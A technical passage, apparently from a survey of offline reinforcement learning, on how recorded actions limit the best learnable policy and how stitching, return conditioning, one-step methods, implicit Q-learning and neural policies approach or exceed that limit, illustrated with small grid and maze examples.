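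As the proof above shows, if the dataset has an optimal action at every state, then some optimal policy uses only recorded actions, so the best policy confined to the data is also optimal. If the walker always starts in the same place, the dataset only needs optimal actions at the states along one optimal route. The dataset here contains 21 of the 5×5 grid's 144 legal combinations of cell and move. Adding the four diagonal moves from (0,0) to (4,4) would have closed the gap, but whoever collects the data rarely knows in advance which moves are needed.

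Those four moves need not come from one trajectory either. If 250 random walks each take four moves from the start, choosing evenly among legal moves, the chance that at least one is the perfect diagonal is about 15%. The same number of moves, a thousand, drawn singly and evenly from all 144, would contain all four diagonal moves about 99.6% of the time. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes this point about scheduling problems, where no dataset of practical size is likely to contain a complete optimal trajectory but many contain useful transitions from different ones. It also describes the opposite case, a dataset of high-quality schedules that cluster in a narrow region. If a useful alternative is missing there, the dataset provides no evidence for conservative offline learning to give it a high value.

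When the right action is missing, one can still bound the damage. Let c be the most that the restriction costs at any single recorded state, measured with the true optimal values:

```
c = max over s in D of [ max over all a of Q*(s, a)  −  max over a in A_D(s) of Q*(s, a) ]

V*(s) − V_D(s)  ≤  c + γc + γ²c + …  =  c / (1 − γ)
```

The inequality holds because a confined policy can always take the recorded action with the highest Q*, which loses at most c at each step compared with acting optimally. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar bound for a slightly different restriction, which allows only actions whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold ε. Raising ε excludes more of the rare actions, so the best value under the restriction stays the same or falls.

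The bound is often loose. The worst recorded cell on the grid is (3,2), where the only recorded move goes back to (3,1) and wastes two moves. At γ = 0.99, those two moves reduce the discounted return by about 1.95, so the bound allows a loss of about 195, while the actual loss from the start is about 3.8. The bound does show that a small loss per decision can become a large one when the task is long.

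### The toy task of Xu and colleagues

The 5×5 grid task is similar to, but smaller than, the one Xu and colleagues used when they introduced the term action-stitching. On their dataset of two roundabout walks and some random moves, action-stitching reaches the goal in 11 steps and state-stitching in 7 or 8.

Xu and colleagues say that such methods learn at most the shortest path contained in the dataset. "Path" here must mean a chain of recorded transitions, which can come from different trajectories, because they say that both of their methods stitch the suboptimal trajectories together. On the 5×5 grid, the shortest path in the dataset takes eight moves, while the shortest recorded trajectory takes ten.

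State-stitching takes "7 or 8" steps, rather than always the same shortest number, because two first moves have equal value in the task and lead to different routes. The routes probably differ in length because the values come from the dataset, while the walker is free to take moves the dataset lacks. The same thing happens on the 5×5 grid if the walker always goes to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number on the map above, using only the kinds of move that appear in the data. It goes from (0,0) to (1,0) and then diagonally to (2,1), where it can go next to (2,2) or (3,1), both numbered 4. The whole route takes five moves through (2,2) but six through (3,1). The numbers count only recorded moves, so they don't reflect the diagonal shortcut from (2,2) to the goal, which is better than any from (3,1). To find a five-move route every time, the walker would need values that count the shortcuts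 too.

The 11 steps and the 7 or 8 steps illustrate the two rules fairly, but 7 or 8 is not quite the limit of state-stitching. Xu and colleagues also point out that the walker's freedom in this example depends on having few states and actions and plenty of coverage. For instance, the walker can tell from the records at cell (5,4) that moving up and to the right leads to (6,5).

### A maze where cloning does just as well

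Action-stitching does no better than plain cloning if the trajectories offer no useful choice where they meet. Hepburn and colleagues show this in a 10×10 maze where an agent can move in four directions and must reach a star. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the star gives 10. The dataset contains four trajectories that pass through 57 different cells.

Batch-constrained Q-learning reaches the star from only 11 of the 57 cells, the same as behavioural cloning. In each cell it picks the recorded action with the highest estimated value, but few cells in this dataset have more than one recorded action. Where there is only one, it takes the same action as behavioural cloning.

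The state-constrained version, which performs state-stitching, reaches the star from all 57 cells. Hepburn and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, its policy is at least as good as the batch-constrained one from every state in the dataset. This holds for the same reason as in the four rows of the grid table, which is that adding arrows to a graph cannot make its best path worse.

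The gap between 11 and 57 is large because the maze favors the state-constrained learner. That learner is given a correct rule for which cells are adjacent, while the four trajectories offer so few alternatives that action-stitching has almost nothing to recombine. The batch-constrained figure would rise with more crossings. On the 5×5 grid, which has a single crossing, both methods reach the goal from every recorded cell and differ only in the number of moves.

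### When no recorded path reaches the goal

A small change makes the grid like the maze. Deleting the move from (2,1) to (2,2) forces the walker to take B's slow way in, which raises the best total from 8 to 10. Deleting the move from (1,2) to (2,2) as well cuts the start off from the goal. The dataset still contains 19 of its 21 transitions and all 20 of its cells, and the five-move state-stitched route remains. But no policy confined to recorded actions can reach the goal from the start, whatever its weights or values.

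The limit still holds in this case, but it applies to whatever else the walker can earn, such as partial rewards along the way.

The two deletions also make the dataset incoherent, since (2,1) and (1,2) now appear as next states but have no recorded actions of their own. The maximum in the update then has no actions to range over, so the program must supply a value. If it supplies zero, a dead end again looks like an exit with no further penalty. The same can happen when an ordinary recording stops at a time limit, and a program should not treat such a stop as a true ending.

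*Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) joins the early part of one patient's treatment record to the later part of another's when the two patients pass through similar states. If a clinical dataset is too sparse or too varied to contain such a pair of states, the method generates the missing segment with a Schrödinger bridge, a technique for producing a path between two given endpoints.

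Methods that only select from the dataset cannot fill such a hole. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026), which concerns robot data, describes methods that select useful demonstrations, segments or single transitions without changing the recorded actions. These methods remove arrows or show some of them to the learner more often. *NEEDLEWORK* itself checks short bridges between recorded segments and then adds them to the data. Each bridge is a new arrow, so the limit then applies to the larger graph.

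### What changes when transitions are random

If an action can lead to several next states, a policy no longer follows one path, and the ceiling becomes the best expected return:

```
V_D(s) = max over a in A_D(s) of  Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [ r + γ V_D(s′) ]
```

where p is the true probability of each next state. The proof needs a small change. Suppose some confined policy π did better than V_D somewhere, and let δ > 0 be its largest advantage over V_D at any state. At every state, V_D is at least the average, over π's own actions, of the immediate reward plus γV_D at the next state. The value of π is the same average with its own value in place of V_D. The two values therefore differ by at most γδ in π's favour at every state, including the one where they differ by δ. That gives δ ≤ γδ, which is impossible when γ is below 1. The argument assumes that every state the walker might land in has a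 recorded action, which is harder to guarantee when landings are random.

Recorded actions still limit the best achievable policy when outcomes are random, but the learner can no longer find this limit from the graph of recorded transitions, because the graph doesn't show how likely each outcome was. Suppose a cell has two recorded exits. The safe one always takes four moves to reach the goal. The risky one takes either one move or twelve, with equal probability, for an average of 6.5, so the best policy takes the safe exit. If the dataset contains the risky exit only once, and that attempt was lucky, the graph has a one-move path to the goal. Batch-constrained Q-learning then picks the risky exit and predicts one move, but takes 6.5 on average.

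The chance of this mistake is 50% with one record of the risky exit and about 5.5% with ten, since at least eight of the ten would have to be lucky. Return-weighted cloning made the same error on the two-armed slot machine, but here more data corrects it. Fujimoto and colleagues state that a policy's learned value is right for every reward function if and only if the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities wherever the policy goes, which may take infinitely many samples.

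Guarantees for random environments therefore come with an error term. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews such results and gives the best achievable worst-case shortfall from the true optimum, up to constant factors, as

```
√( H³ S C* / n )
```

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and n is the amount of data. C* is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often the behaviour policy does. Four times as much data halves the error. Doubling the length of the task multiplies it by about 2.8.

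C* depends on coverage. If the behaviour policy takes an optimal action a hundred times less often than the optimal policy would, C* is at least 100 and the error bound is at least ten times what it would be with C* = 1. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the optimal policy needs, C* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however large n is. More recordings from the same policy reduce uncertainty about where the recorded actions lead, but they don't add actions that the policy never takes.

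## Why do some methods miss the best path in the data?

Batch-constrained Q-learning reaches V_D, the in-sample optimum, because it passes back the value of the best recorded action. Many cloning methods rank recorded actions in other ways and can miss the best path even in a small dataset.

### A good option that usually ended badly

Suppose a walker at cell s has two recorded options. Option x reaches the goal in 5 moves. Option y takes one move to a junction m, which has a quick exit of 2 moves and a slow exit of 20. Every move costs 1 and γ = 1. The dataset holds 100 runs:

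| Runs | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | s, then x to the goal | −5 |
| 45 | s, then y to m, then the slow exit | −21 |
| 5 | A distant cell, then 30 moves to m, then the quick exit | −32 |

One recorded action in ten at m is therefore the quick exit. The best path from s that uses only recorded moves is y followed by the quick exit. It takes 3 moves, so V_D(s) = −3. No recorded trajectory follows the whole path.

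### Choosing trajectories by their return

The simplest way to use rewards is to keep the runs with the highest returns and clone them. *Decision Transformer* (2021) calls this percentile behavioural cloning. In the 10% version, the learner trains on the top tenth of recorded timesteps, ordered by the return of the run they came from. In the example, these all come from runs that took x, so the clone takes 5 moves. A looser filter doesn't help, because the quick exit is in the runs with the worst returns in the dataset. Those runs made 30 moves before the exit, so the filter lets them in last.

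*Decision Transformer* introduces this filter only as a comparison, and points out that finding the best percentage requires trying out the policies, which an offline learner cannot do. The paper's main method uses all the data to train a sequence model, which learns to predict each recorded action from the history so far and the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run. At run time the user asks for a high return. This method did better than every version of the filter in most of the games.

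Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse the whole family. With unlimited data, asking for return g gives the policy

```
π(a|s, g) = μ(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s)
```

where P(g|s, a) is the probability that a run that took action a in state s went on to earn g. The factor μ(a|s) is the same one that appears in weighted cloning, so the ceiling is the same. But if no run from s earned g, the formula is zero divided by zero.

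In the example, the walker cannot use −3 as its target at s, because no run from s earned it. A target of −5 leads to x. A target of −21 leads to y, and the target then becomes −20 at m, which selects the slow exit. To take the 3-move path, the walker would need a target of −21 at s and then a switch to −2 at m, which nobody would choose without already knowing that path.

### What return conditioning provably lacks

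Return conditioning does come with a guarantee. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, a run has H steps, and each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most ε. Suppose also that a fraction of at least p of the runs from each starting state earn the requested return, and that the target falls by each reward received. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy then misses the requested return by at most

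```
ε (1/p + 2) H²
```

on average. With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and p = 0.1, this is 1.2, out of a largest possible return of 10. In a deterministic environment the shortfall is zero, so asking for the optimal return gives an optimal policy. The catch is that some recorded runs must already have earned that return.

Their stitching counterexample has the same structure as the x/y dataset. In some runs, the agent starts at a first state, picks one of two actions with equal probability and, if it reaches a middle state, always takes the bad action there. In other runs, it starts at the middle state and takes the good action, which earns a reward of 1. With the usual way of setting targets, the conditioned policy never earns the reward from the first state. No choice of targets makes it take the right path more than half the time, even with infinite data. Dynamic programming, which passes values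 back through single transitions, finds the path easily.

The method can also need a very large amount of data when good runs exist but are rare. In a second example, the first choice leads to one of two branches. The better branch gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent repeats an action that the behaviour policy takes one time in ten. The worse branch gives 0.5 per step for repeating an action that the policy takes half the time. A modest return is more likely to have come from the worse branch, so conditioning on one favours that branch. Only a return above H/2 identifies the better branch, and seeing one takes on the order of 10^(H/2) runs, or ten billion for H = 20. Dynamic programming needs only the individual transitions, which are common. Percentile cloning has a similar problem to the first method, since the fraction of runs worth keeping may be exponentially small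 in H.

These results leave open whether a neural network could extrapolate to a return that no recorded run had earned. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall. Some runs went up from the start and missed the goal, while others started on the left and reached it. RvS, a return-conditioned method with a simple network, combined the two kinds of run almost as well as the dynamic programming methods. But when the researchers added runs that went right from the start, RvS did no better than percentile cloning. They concluded that RvS had succeeded on the first dataset by copying the most common behaviour until it reached a state where conditioning on the requested return led it to the goal. Decision Transformer failed even on the first dataset, because it conditions on the whole history and no run with that history had turned towards the goal.

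### Changing the labels instead of the learner

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the impossibility result by changing the target. At every step, its method conditions on the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, even if that return comes from a different run than the previous target. The paper proves that this is at least as good as standard conditioning. In the example, the method still takes x, because the best return recorded from s is −5.

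They then relabel the data. Each pass replaces a recorded return-to-go with the immediate reward plus the best return-to-go recorded from the next state, if that sum is higher. One pass changes the label on y from −21 to −1 + (−2) = −3, so the walker now chooses y. (Their formal version also distinguishes states by step number, which this example ignores.) In a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes are enough to reach the in-sample optimum.

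Liu and colleagues distinguish relabelling from dynamic programming because each relabelling pass relies only on returns established in the previous pass. But value iteration, a textbook form of dynamic programming, works in much the same way. So the result seems to show that return conditioning can reach the best recorded path once something like dynamic programming has prepared its labels. Their experiments fit this reading. On D4RL's medium-sized ant mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, their method scored at most 3.4 out of 100 without relabelling. A version with a learned Q function scored about 50 on the one medium maze where they report it.

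Conditioning on a goal has a similar weakness. *MGDA* (Lei, Zhang and Wang, 2025) starts from weighted cloning methods that learn to reach a given goal but cannot join trajectories. It gives a recorded action a new goal from a different trajectory, after using a learned model to check that this second trajectory passes within one step of the original goal. This improved stitching in mazes. The gain again comes from better labels on the same recorded actions.

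Distant outcomes also make poor labels because they reveal little about any one action. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained clones on goals that lay further and further ahead in the recordings. The clones got much worse, even though they were tested only on nearby subgoals from a perfect planner. Policies trained with reinforcement learning objectives declined less. If a robot has to place three objects, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't determine which object to pick up first. A return summed over many steps is presumably a poor label for the same reason.

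### One-step methods

Learning values from single transitions avoids judging an action by what came before it. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the simplest way to use such values. The learner estimates the Q function of the behaviour policy, the one that made the recordings, then improves the policy once, for example by advantage-weighted cloning, and stops. It never has to estimate the values of any other policy.

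One-step methods can stitch. On the 5×5 grid, the behaviour policy's values are −9 for starting along trajectory A and −11 for starting along B. At the crossing, they are −6 for staying on A and −4 for switching to B. Choosing the higher-valued action each time gives the eight-move route, the best in the data.

They fail on the x/y dataset:

```
V(m)    = 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−20) = −18.2
Q(s, y) = −1 + V(m)                = −19.2
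Q(s, x)                            = −5
```

Weighted cloning therefore favours x, and a higher α only strengthens this bias. The same learner would act well at m, where the quick exit has an advantage of +16.2 and the slow one −1.8. But the value of y is calculated as if the walker will keep choosing exits as the behaviour policy did, so the improved policy never reaches m.

A second round would correct this. The improved policy takes the quick exit, so its value at m is close to −2, and re-estimating y gives about −3. In longer tasks, the correction may have to pass back through many junctions, one per round.

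Repeating the process has a cost, though. The learned values contain errors, and if these depend mainly on the dataset, they act like a hidden reward ε added to the real one:

```
estimated Q(s, a) = true Q(s, a) + E[ ε(s₀, a₀) + γε(s₁, a₁) + … ]
```

Each round shifts the policy towards states and actions where ε is high. These tend to have little data, so the next round's errors are larger. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. They compared one round, several rounds and continual updating, using the same penalised policy improvement in each. On hopper-medium, a dataset from a partly trained one-legged robot, one round scored 83.3, several rounds 53.0 and continual updating 54.2. But on data from a two-legged running robot that acted at random, one round scored 6.9, several rounds 13.7 and continual updating 16.3.

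Several rounds of policy improvement helped with random data, which cover many actions but let little reward propagate back through the behaviour policy's values. Mixing in surprisingly few runs from the partly trained policy was enough for one round to do better than several.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to pass back something close to the best recorded value without alternating between a policy and its values. They train V and Q on recorded actions only, with two losses:

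```
L_V = E_(s,a)~data       [ w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ]
L_Q = E_(s,a,r,s′)~data  [ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

where w = τ if Q(s, a) ≥ V(s), and w = 1 − τ otherwise
```

The policy then comes from ordinary advantage-weighted cloning, with A = Q − V. It has no influence on the values.

The user sets τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5 both kinds of error count equally, so V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions, as in a one-step method. At τ = 0.9 an action that is better than V(s) counts nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount, which pulls V(s) upwards. The number that minimises this lopsided squared error is called the τ-expectile. At m it satisfies

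```
τ × 0.1 × (−2 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × (V + 20)
```

and the walker's choice at s depends on τ as follows.

| τ | V(m) | Q(s, y) | Better option at s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18.2 | −19.2 | x |
| 0.7 | −16.3 | −17.3 | x |
| 0.9 | −11 | −12 | x |
| 0.99 | −3.5 | −4.5 | y |
| Limit as τ → 1 | −2 | −3 | y |

The switch happens at τ = 72/73, or about 0.986.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches V_D(s) at every state, the value of taking the best recorded action there and at every later state. The proof works because an expectile rises with τ and approaches the largest value in the distribution without exceeding it. Implicit Q-learning therefore covers the whole range between one-step values and those of batch-constrained Q-learning.

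A single loss that took the expectile of r + γQ(s′, a′) directly would be simpler, but it would overvalue actions that sometimes turn out well by chance. In the earlier example, a cell has a safe exit that always takes four moves and a risky one that takes one or twelve with equal probability. At τ = 0.99, the expectile of −1 and −12 is −1.11, so the risky exit looks better than the safe one, which scores −4. With two losses, Q first averages over outcomes, which gives the risky exit −6.5, and the expectile then applies only across actions.

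Kostrikov and colleagues show the advantage of implicit Q-learning over one-step values in a small U-shaped maze. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10, and a quarter of all moves send the agent to a random cell. The dataset has one optimal trajectory and 99 made of random actions. The one-step values fall to nearly zero a short way from the goal, because they are calculated as if the agent will mostly keep moving at random, and the resulting policy is poor. With τ = 0.95, implicit Q-learning gives values close to the true optimal ones and a much better policy.

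### Why not set τ to 0.999?

The rarer the good action is, the higher τ needs to be. If only one recorded action in fifty at m were the quick exit, V(m) at τ = 0.99 would be about −8 and the walker would go back to choosing x. It would choose y only if τ were above 0.997. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used expectiles to estimate the best return-to-go in a simulated maze. When 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 was enough for stitching, but 0.85 was not. When only 1% did, they needed 0.99, and 0.90 failed. Implementations normally use one τ for every state, even though good actions are rarer in some states than in others.

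A high τ also gives more weight to actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten recorded actions at some state are all worth −10, but the learned Q function puts five at −7 and five at −13. The expectile of these estimates is −10 at τ = 0.5, −8.8 at τ = 0.7 and −7.06 at τ = 0.99. If new errors of this size arise at each of twenty successive states, the overestimate at the first state is about 24 for τ = 0.7 and 59 for τ = 0.99.

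Random outcomes cause such errors when there are few samples. With only one record of the risky exit, the separate losses cannot average over its possible outcomes. In a continuous environment, the averaging depends on the network producing similar outputs for similar states. Training also becomes harder at τ = 0.99 because a few records receive most of the weight in the loss.

In practice, users set τ well below 1. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for ant mazes and 0.7 for locomotion, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still gives 0.7 as typical. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%, about as much as leaving out reward normalisation. With τ at 0.7 or 0.9, the method would choose x in the example. It can reach the best recorded path in theory, but the usual settings don't guarantee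 it.

### How much the values matter in the mazes

The scores below are averages of the D4RL scores that Kostrikov and colleagues report. On this scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | What favours one recorded action over another | Locomotion | Small ant mazes | Medium and large ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Frequency only | 51.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 |
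| 10% cloning | Return of the whole run | 74.0 | 56.5 | 5.3 |
| Decision Transformer | Requested return-to-go | 74.7 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| One-step | Behaviour policy's values | 76.1 | 62.5 | 0.1 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Upper expectile of values | 76.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 |

The last four methods score about the same on locomotion, where the datasets include many near-optimal runs. Only implicit Q-learning does well on the medium and large mazes, where the datasets contain few or no such runs.

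The methods differ in more than their values, so we can't attribute the whole gap in the table to values. AWAC keeps re-estimating its critic as the policy improves, yet it averaged only 0.4 on the larger mazes, so taking more than one policy improvement step isn't enough. Better evidence comes from Kostrikov and colleagues, who varied only τ within implicit Q-learning and found that a larger τ improved the ant maze scores. Stitching may not require passing values back, though, since Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that methods trained on observed returns can sometimes stitch when they use neural networks.

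### What "one step" refers to

Xu and colleagues group one-step methods with implicit Q-learning because both clone recorded actions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lists implicit Q-learning as a one-step method, although it notes that the value updates are based on the equations for optimal values. The grouping makes sense for describing which actions the policy can take, but it is misleading about how well the policy chooses among recorded actions. In the example, the one-step method is stuck with 5 moves, while implicit Q-learning can get down to 3.

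*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses the phrase in yet another sense. It leaves value learning unchanged and chains several policy updates, each staying close to the previous policy. With a tabular policy, fixed advantages and exact KL penalties, the extra updates would add nothing, because two updates multiply μ by exp(αA) twice, which is the same as doubling α. With neural networks and implicit Q-learning's values, the results were mixed. Extra updates helped on one dataset from the one-legged robot, but on expert data from two robots they made the policy collapse where a single update had done well. If the learned value of y is −19.2, the walker won't choose it however many policy updates are made.

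## Does the limit hold with neural networks and continuous actions?

The proof that no stitched policy beats V_D assumes that one can list the actions recorded at each state. A robot with real-valued joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so each recorded state usually has only one recorded action. The graph of recorded transitions then splits into separate chains, one per trajectory, and the best path from any recorded state is the rest of its trajectory. Taken literally, the limit rules out any stitching on such data and is undefined at unrecorded states.

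Neural networks can exceed this limit because they treat similar states alike. The same property lets them output actions that nobody recorded. These new actions may be better or worse than the recorded ones, depending on how the network combines the recorded actions.

### Averaging the actions at one state

Take a single state where the dataset holds several actions a₁, a₂, and so on. Each is a number or a list of numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors. A common kind of policy outputs one action m and learns it by squared error. With the weights wᵢ = exp(αA(s, aᵢ)) from advantage-weighted cloning, the loss and its minimum are

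```
L(m) = Σᵢ wᵢ ‖m − aᵢ‖²

dL/dm = 2 Σᵢ wᵢ (m − aᵢ) = 0

m = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ
```

The policy outputs the weighted mean of the recorded actions. For a Gaussian policy, which samples actions from a bell curve around m, the fitted m is also this weighted mean, because the log-density of an action a contains −‖a − m‖² divided by a constant.

All the weights are positive, so m is a mixture of recorded actions. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the recorded actions. For single numbers, it is the interval from the smallest recorded action to the largest, and for points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Raising α moves m towards the best recorded action but never out of the hull. Park and colleagues criticize weighted cloning for this limit because it prevents the policy from following the value function to better actions outside the hull. Zhou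 and colleagues chose weighted cloning because the same limit keeps the policy close to the data.

Averaging recorded actions can produce other actions in their convex hull, most of which nobody recorded, so it can beat the tabular limit. Suppose an action a is worth −(a − 0.3)², and the dataset contains the actions 0.2 and 0.4. Both are worth −0.01, so they get equal weights and the policy outputs 0.3, which is worth 0. A policy restricted to the two recorded actions can only get −0.01.

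Averaging is safe here because the value curve is concave (it bends downwards everywhere), so the average action has at least the average value of the recorded actions, though it may have a lower value than the best of them. If the dataset contained 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the policy at α = 1 would output about 0.4, which is worse than 0.3. And if the best action were 0.6, no weighting of 0.2 and 0.4 could produce an action above 0.4.

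The hull may also add nothing useful. On the 5×5 grid, suppose the walker could make any mixture of the moves in trajectories A and B. Every move in A and B raises the sum of the coordinates by at most 1, so every mixture does too, and raising the sum from 0 to 8 still takes at least eight moves. For example, averaging the trajectories' first moves, to (1,0) and (0,1), gives a new move of (0.5, 0.5), which points straight at the goal but also raises the sum by only 1.

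Averaging does harm when good actions lie on either side of a bad one. Suppose −1 steers left around an obstacle, +1 steers right around it, and both are equally good. The weighted mean is 0 at every α, so the policy drives into the obstacle, which is worse than anything in the data. If steering left has the higher advantage, by Δ, the mean becomes m = −tanh(αΔ/2). If the obstacle covers −0.5 to 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the policy misses it only when α is above about 5.5.

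*MARS Policy* (2026) describes collisions of this kind in a navigation task. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that people pick up by the handle or by the rim, where the average of the two grasps may fail to hold the cup. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) uses the example of a robot arm that can put its hand in the same place with its joints in quite different positions.

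It is less clear how often this matters. *Physical AI* reports an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 mm on which squared-error cloning succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for implicit behavioural cloning, which learns a score for each possible action and searches for the best-scoring one. With so tight a tolerance, small errors of any kind can cause failure, so averaging between distinct strategies may not explain the whole gap. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* found few real alternatives in standard simulated robot benchmarks, and policies that output a single action remained competitive there. *MARS Policy* argues that a task needs alternatives only in some of its phases. The harm probably comes mostly from the few points in a task where distinct strategies are available.

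### Policies that keep the alternatives apart

A diffusion policy starts with random noise, and a trained network removes the noise in steps until an action remains. A flow policy also starts with noise, but its network outputs a velocity that moves the noise towards an action. Both can represent several separate clusters of actions, which a single Gaussian cannot.

If such a policy fits the weighted data perfectly at one state, it outputs each recorded action aᵢ with probability wᵢ/Σw, as in the tabular formula. In the obstacle example, it steers left half the time and right half the time, and never hits the obstacle. In the first example, it outputs 0.2 or 0.4 but never 0.3, so its value falls back to −0.01. A more expressive policy therefore avoids the damage from averaging but also loses the gains, and the tabular limit applies again in a stricter form.

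*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a choice among three actions in a plane, where the reward is the sum of the two coordinates. A Gaussian policy trained by advantage-weighted regression missed the intended distribution at every α tested, while samples from a diffusion model matched it. The paper's method, implicit diffusion Q-learning (IDQL), trains a diffusion model as a plain clone of the data. At run time it draws between 32 and 128 candidate actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest learned Q, so it can only choose actions that the clone proposes.

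The clone's candidate actions may vary very little. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that diffusion policies trained on typical robot datasets memorise or nearly memorise them, and often produce only one option per observation. If one demonstrator went left and another went right from two nearly identical camera images, the policy may go left at the first image and right at the second. Drawing 128 candidates at either image would then give the critic 128 versions of the same choice.

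### Why a network can leave the hull

The weighted-mean formula treats each state separately, but a network uses the same parameters at every state, so an action recorded at one state affects the output at others. For example, suppose we fit a straight line to the states 0, 1 and 2, with recorded actions 0, 0 and 1 and equal weights. The best-fitting line is −1/6 + s/2. It gives −0.17 at state 0 and 1.83 at state 4, which is not in the dataset. Both values lie outside the range of recorded actions, 0 to 1.

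Neural networks are more flexible than lines, but *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) notes that the common ReLU networks tend to continue in straight lines beyond their data. The paper studies value functions, where a rising trend at the edge of the hull becomes a large overestimate outside it. The argument depends only on the type of network, so it should also apply to policies unless something limits their output.

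Sampling from a Gaussian policy can also produce actions outside the hull. In the obstacle example, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 38% of its samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5 and hit the obstacle, and about 32% fall outside the hull. With recorded actions of 0.2 and 0.4, the standard deviation is only 0.1, but about 32% of samples still fall outside the hull. Running the mean action instead of sampling avoids this, but in the obstacle example the mean action always hits the obstacle.

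Park and colleagues write that the actions learned by advantage-weighted regression always lie within the convex hull of the dataset's actions. This is exactly true of the mean action at a single state, but the claim is too strong for a network. As evidence, they plot actions from a simulated walking task. The actions from weighted cloning cluster around the origin, while those from a method that follows the gradient of the value function spread out further. The plot is consistent with actions staying inside the hull, but it does not show whether any fell outside.

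However, leaving the hull is not a search for better actions. The loss uses values only to weight recorded actions, so the value of the action −0.17 at state 0 has no effect on the fitted line.

For a similar reason, *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) classifies implicit Q-learning as having a "sample constraint", which restricts it to recorded actions, and criticises it for not generalising to others. The restriction holds exactly for its training targets but only roughly for its policy network. The paper instead proposes allowing any action within a distance ε of a recorded one. With ε = 0.1, this would admit 0.3 in the first example and still exclude 0 in the obstacle example, so it distinguishes the two cases, which averaging does not. Using this extra freedom requires searching the neighbourhood with the value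 function, which weighted cloning does not do.

### When the weights stop mattering

If a state has only one recorded action, the weighted mean is w₁a₁/w₁ = a₁, so the weight has no effect. A network flexible enough to fit every state separately would therefore copy a bad action with weight 0.001 as closely as a good one with weight 20.

Park and colleagues describe this failure in terms of likelihood. All the weights are positive, so every term in the loss raises the probability of its recorded action, good or bad. Raising one action's probability lowers the others' only because the probabilities at a state must add up to 1. If a state has only one recorded action, nothing else recorded there lowers its probability. In theory, a sufficiently expressive network can memorise the whole dataset and fall back to plain cloning.

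The weights have an effect only to the extent that the learner treats different states as the same. A kernel smoother, a simple stand-in for a network, makes this explicit:

```
m(s) = Σᵢ K(s, sᵢ) wᵢaᵢ / Σᵢ K(s, sᵢ) wᵢ
```

Here K is close to 1 for nearby states and close to 0 for distant ones. Suppose two neighbouring states have the recorded actions +1, with an advantage of +1, and −1, with an advantage of −1. If K between them is 1, then at α = 1 the smoother outputs 0.76 at both states, which is close to the good action. If K is 0, it outputs the recorded actions, +1 at one state and −1 at the other, as plain cloning does.

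Researchers saw the same thing in classifiers before it came up in offline reinforcement learning. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that example weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect then fades if the network can separate the training data. Regularising the network with an L2 penalty on its parameters or with batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

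In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang and Chatterji (2021) attribute the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They showed that the weights work again if the usual cross-entropy loss is replaced with one whose tail shrinks more slowly. This remedy probably does not carry over to squared error on continuous actions. A network that reproduces every recorded action has zero loss whatever the weights are, so the loss does not favor good actions over bad ones.

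Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tried training their diffusion policy with advantage weights. With one sampled action per state, the weighted version usually did worse than IDQL. With 64 samples per state, using the one with the highest critic value, it at best matched IDQL. They mention the same worry, that a very expressive model can make all its training examples more likely regardless of weight. Their results fit that explanation but do not rule out others.

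A filter such as binary CRR avoids this failure by giving poor actions a weight of exactly zero. At states where only poor actions were recorded, the network has nothing to memorise, so it generalises from nearby states.

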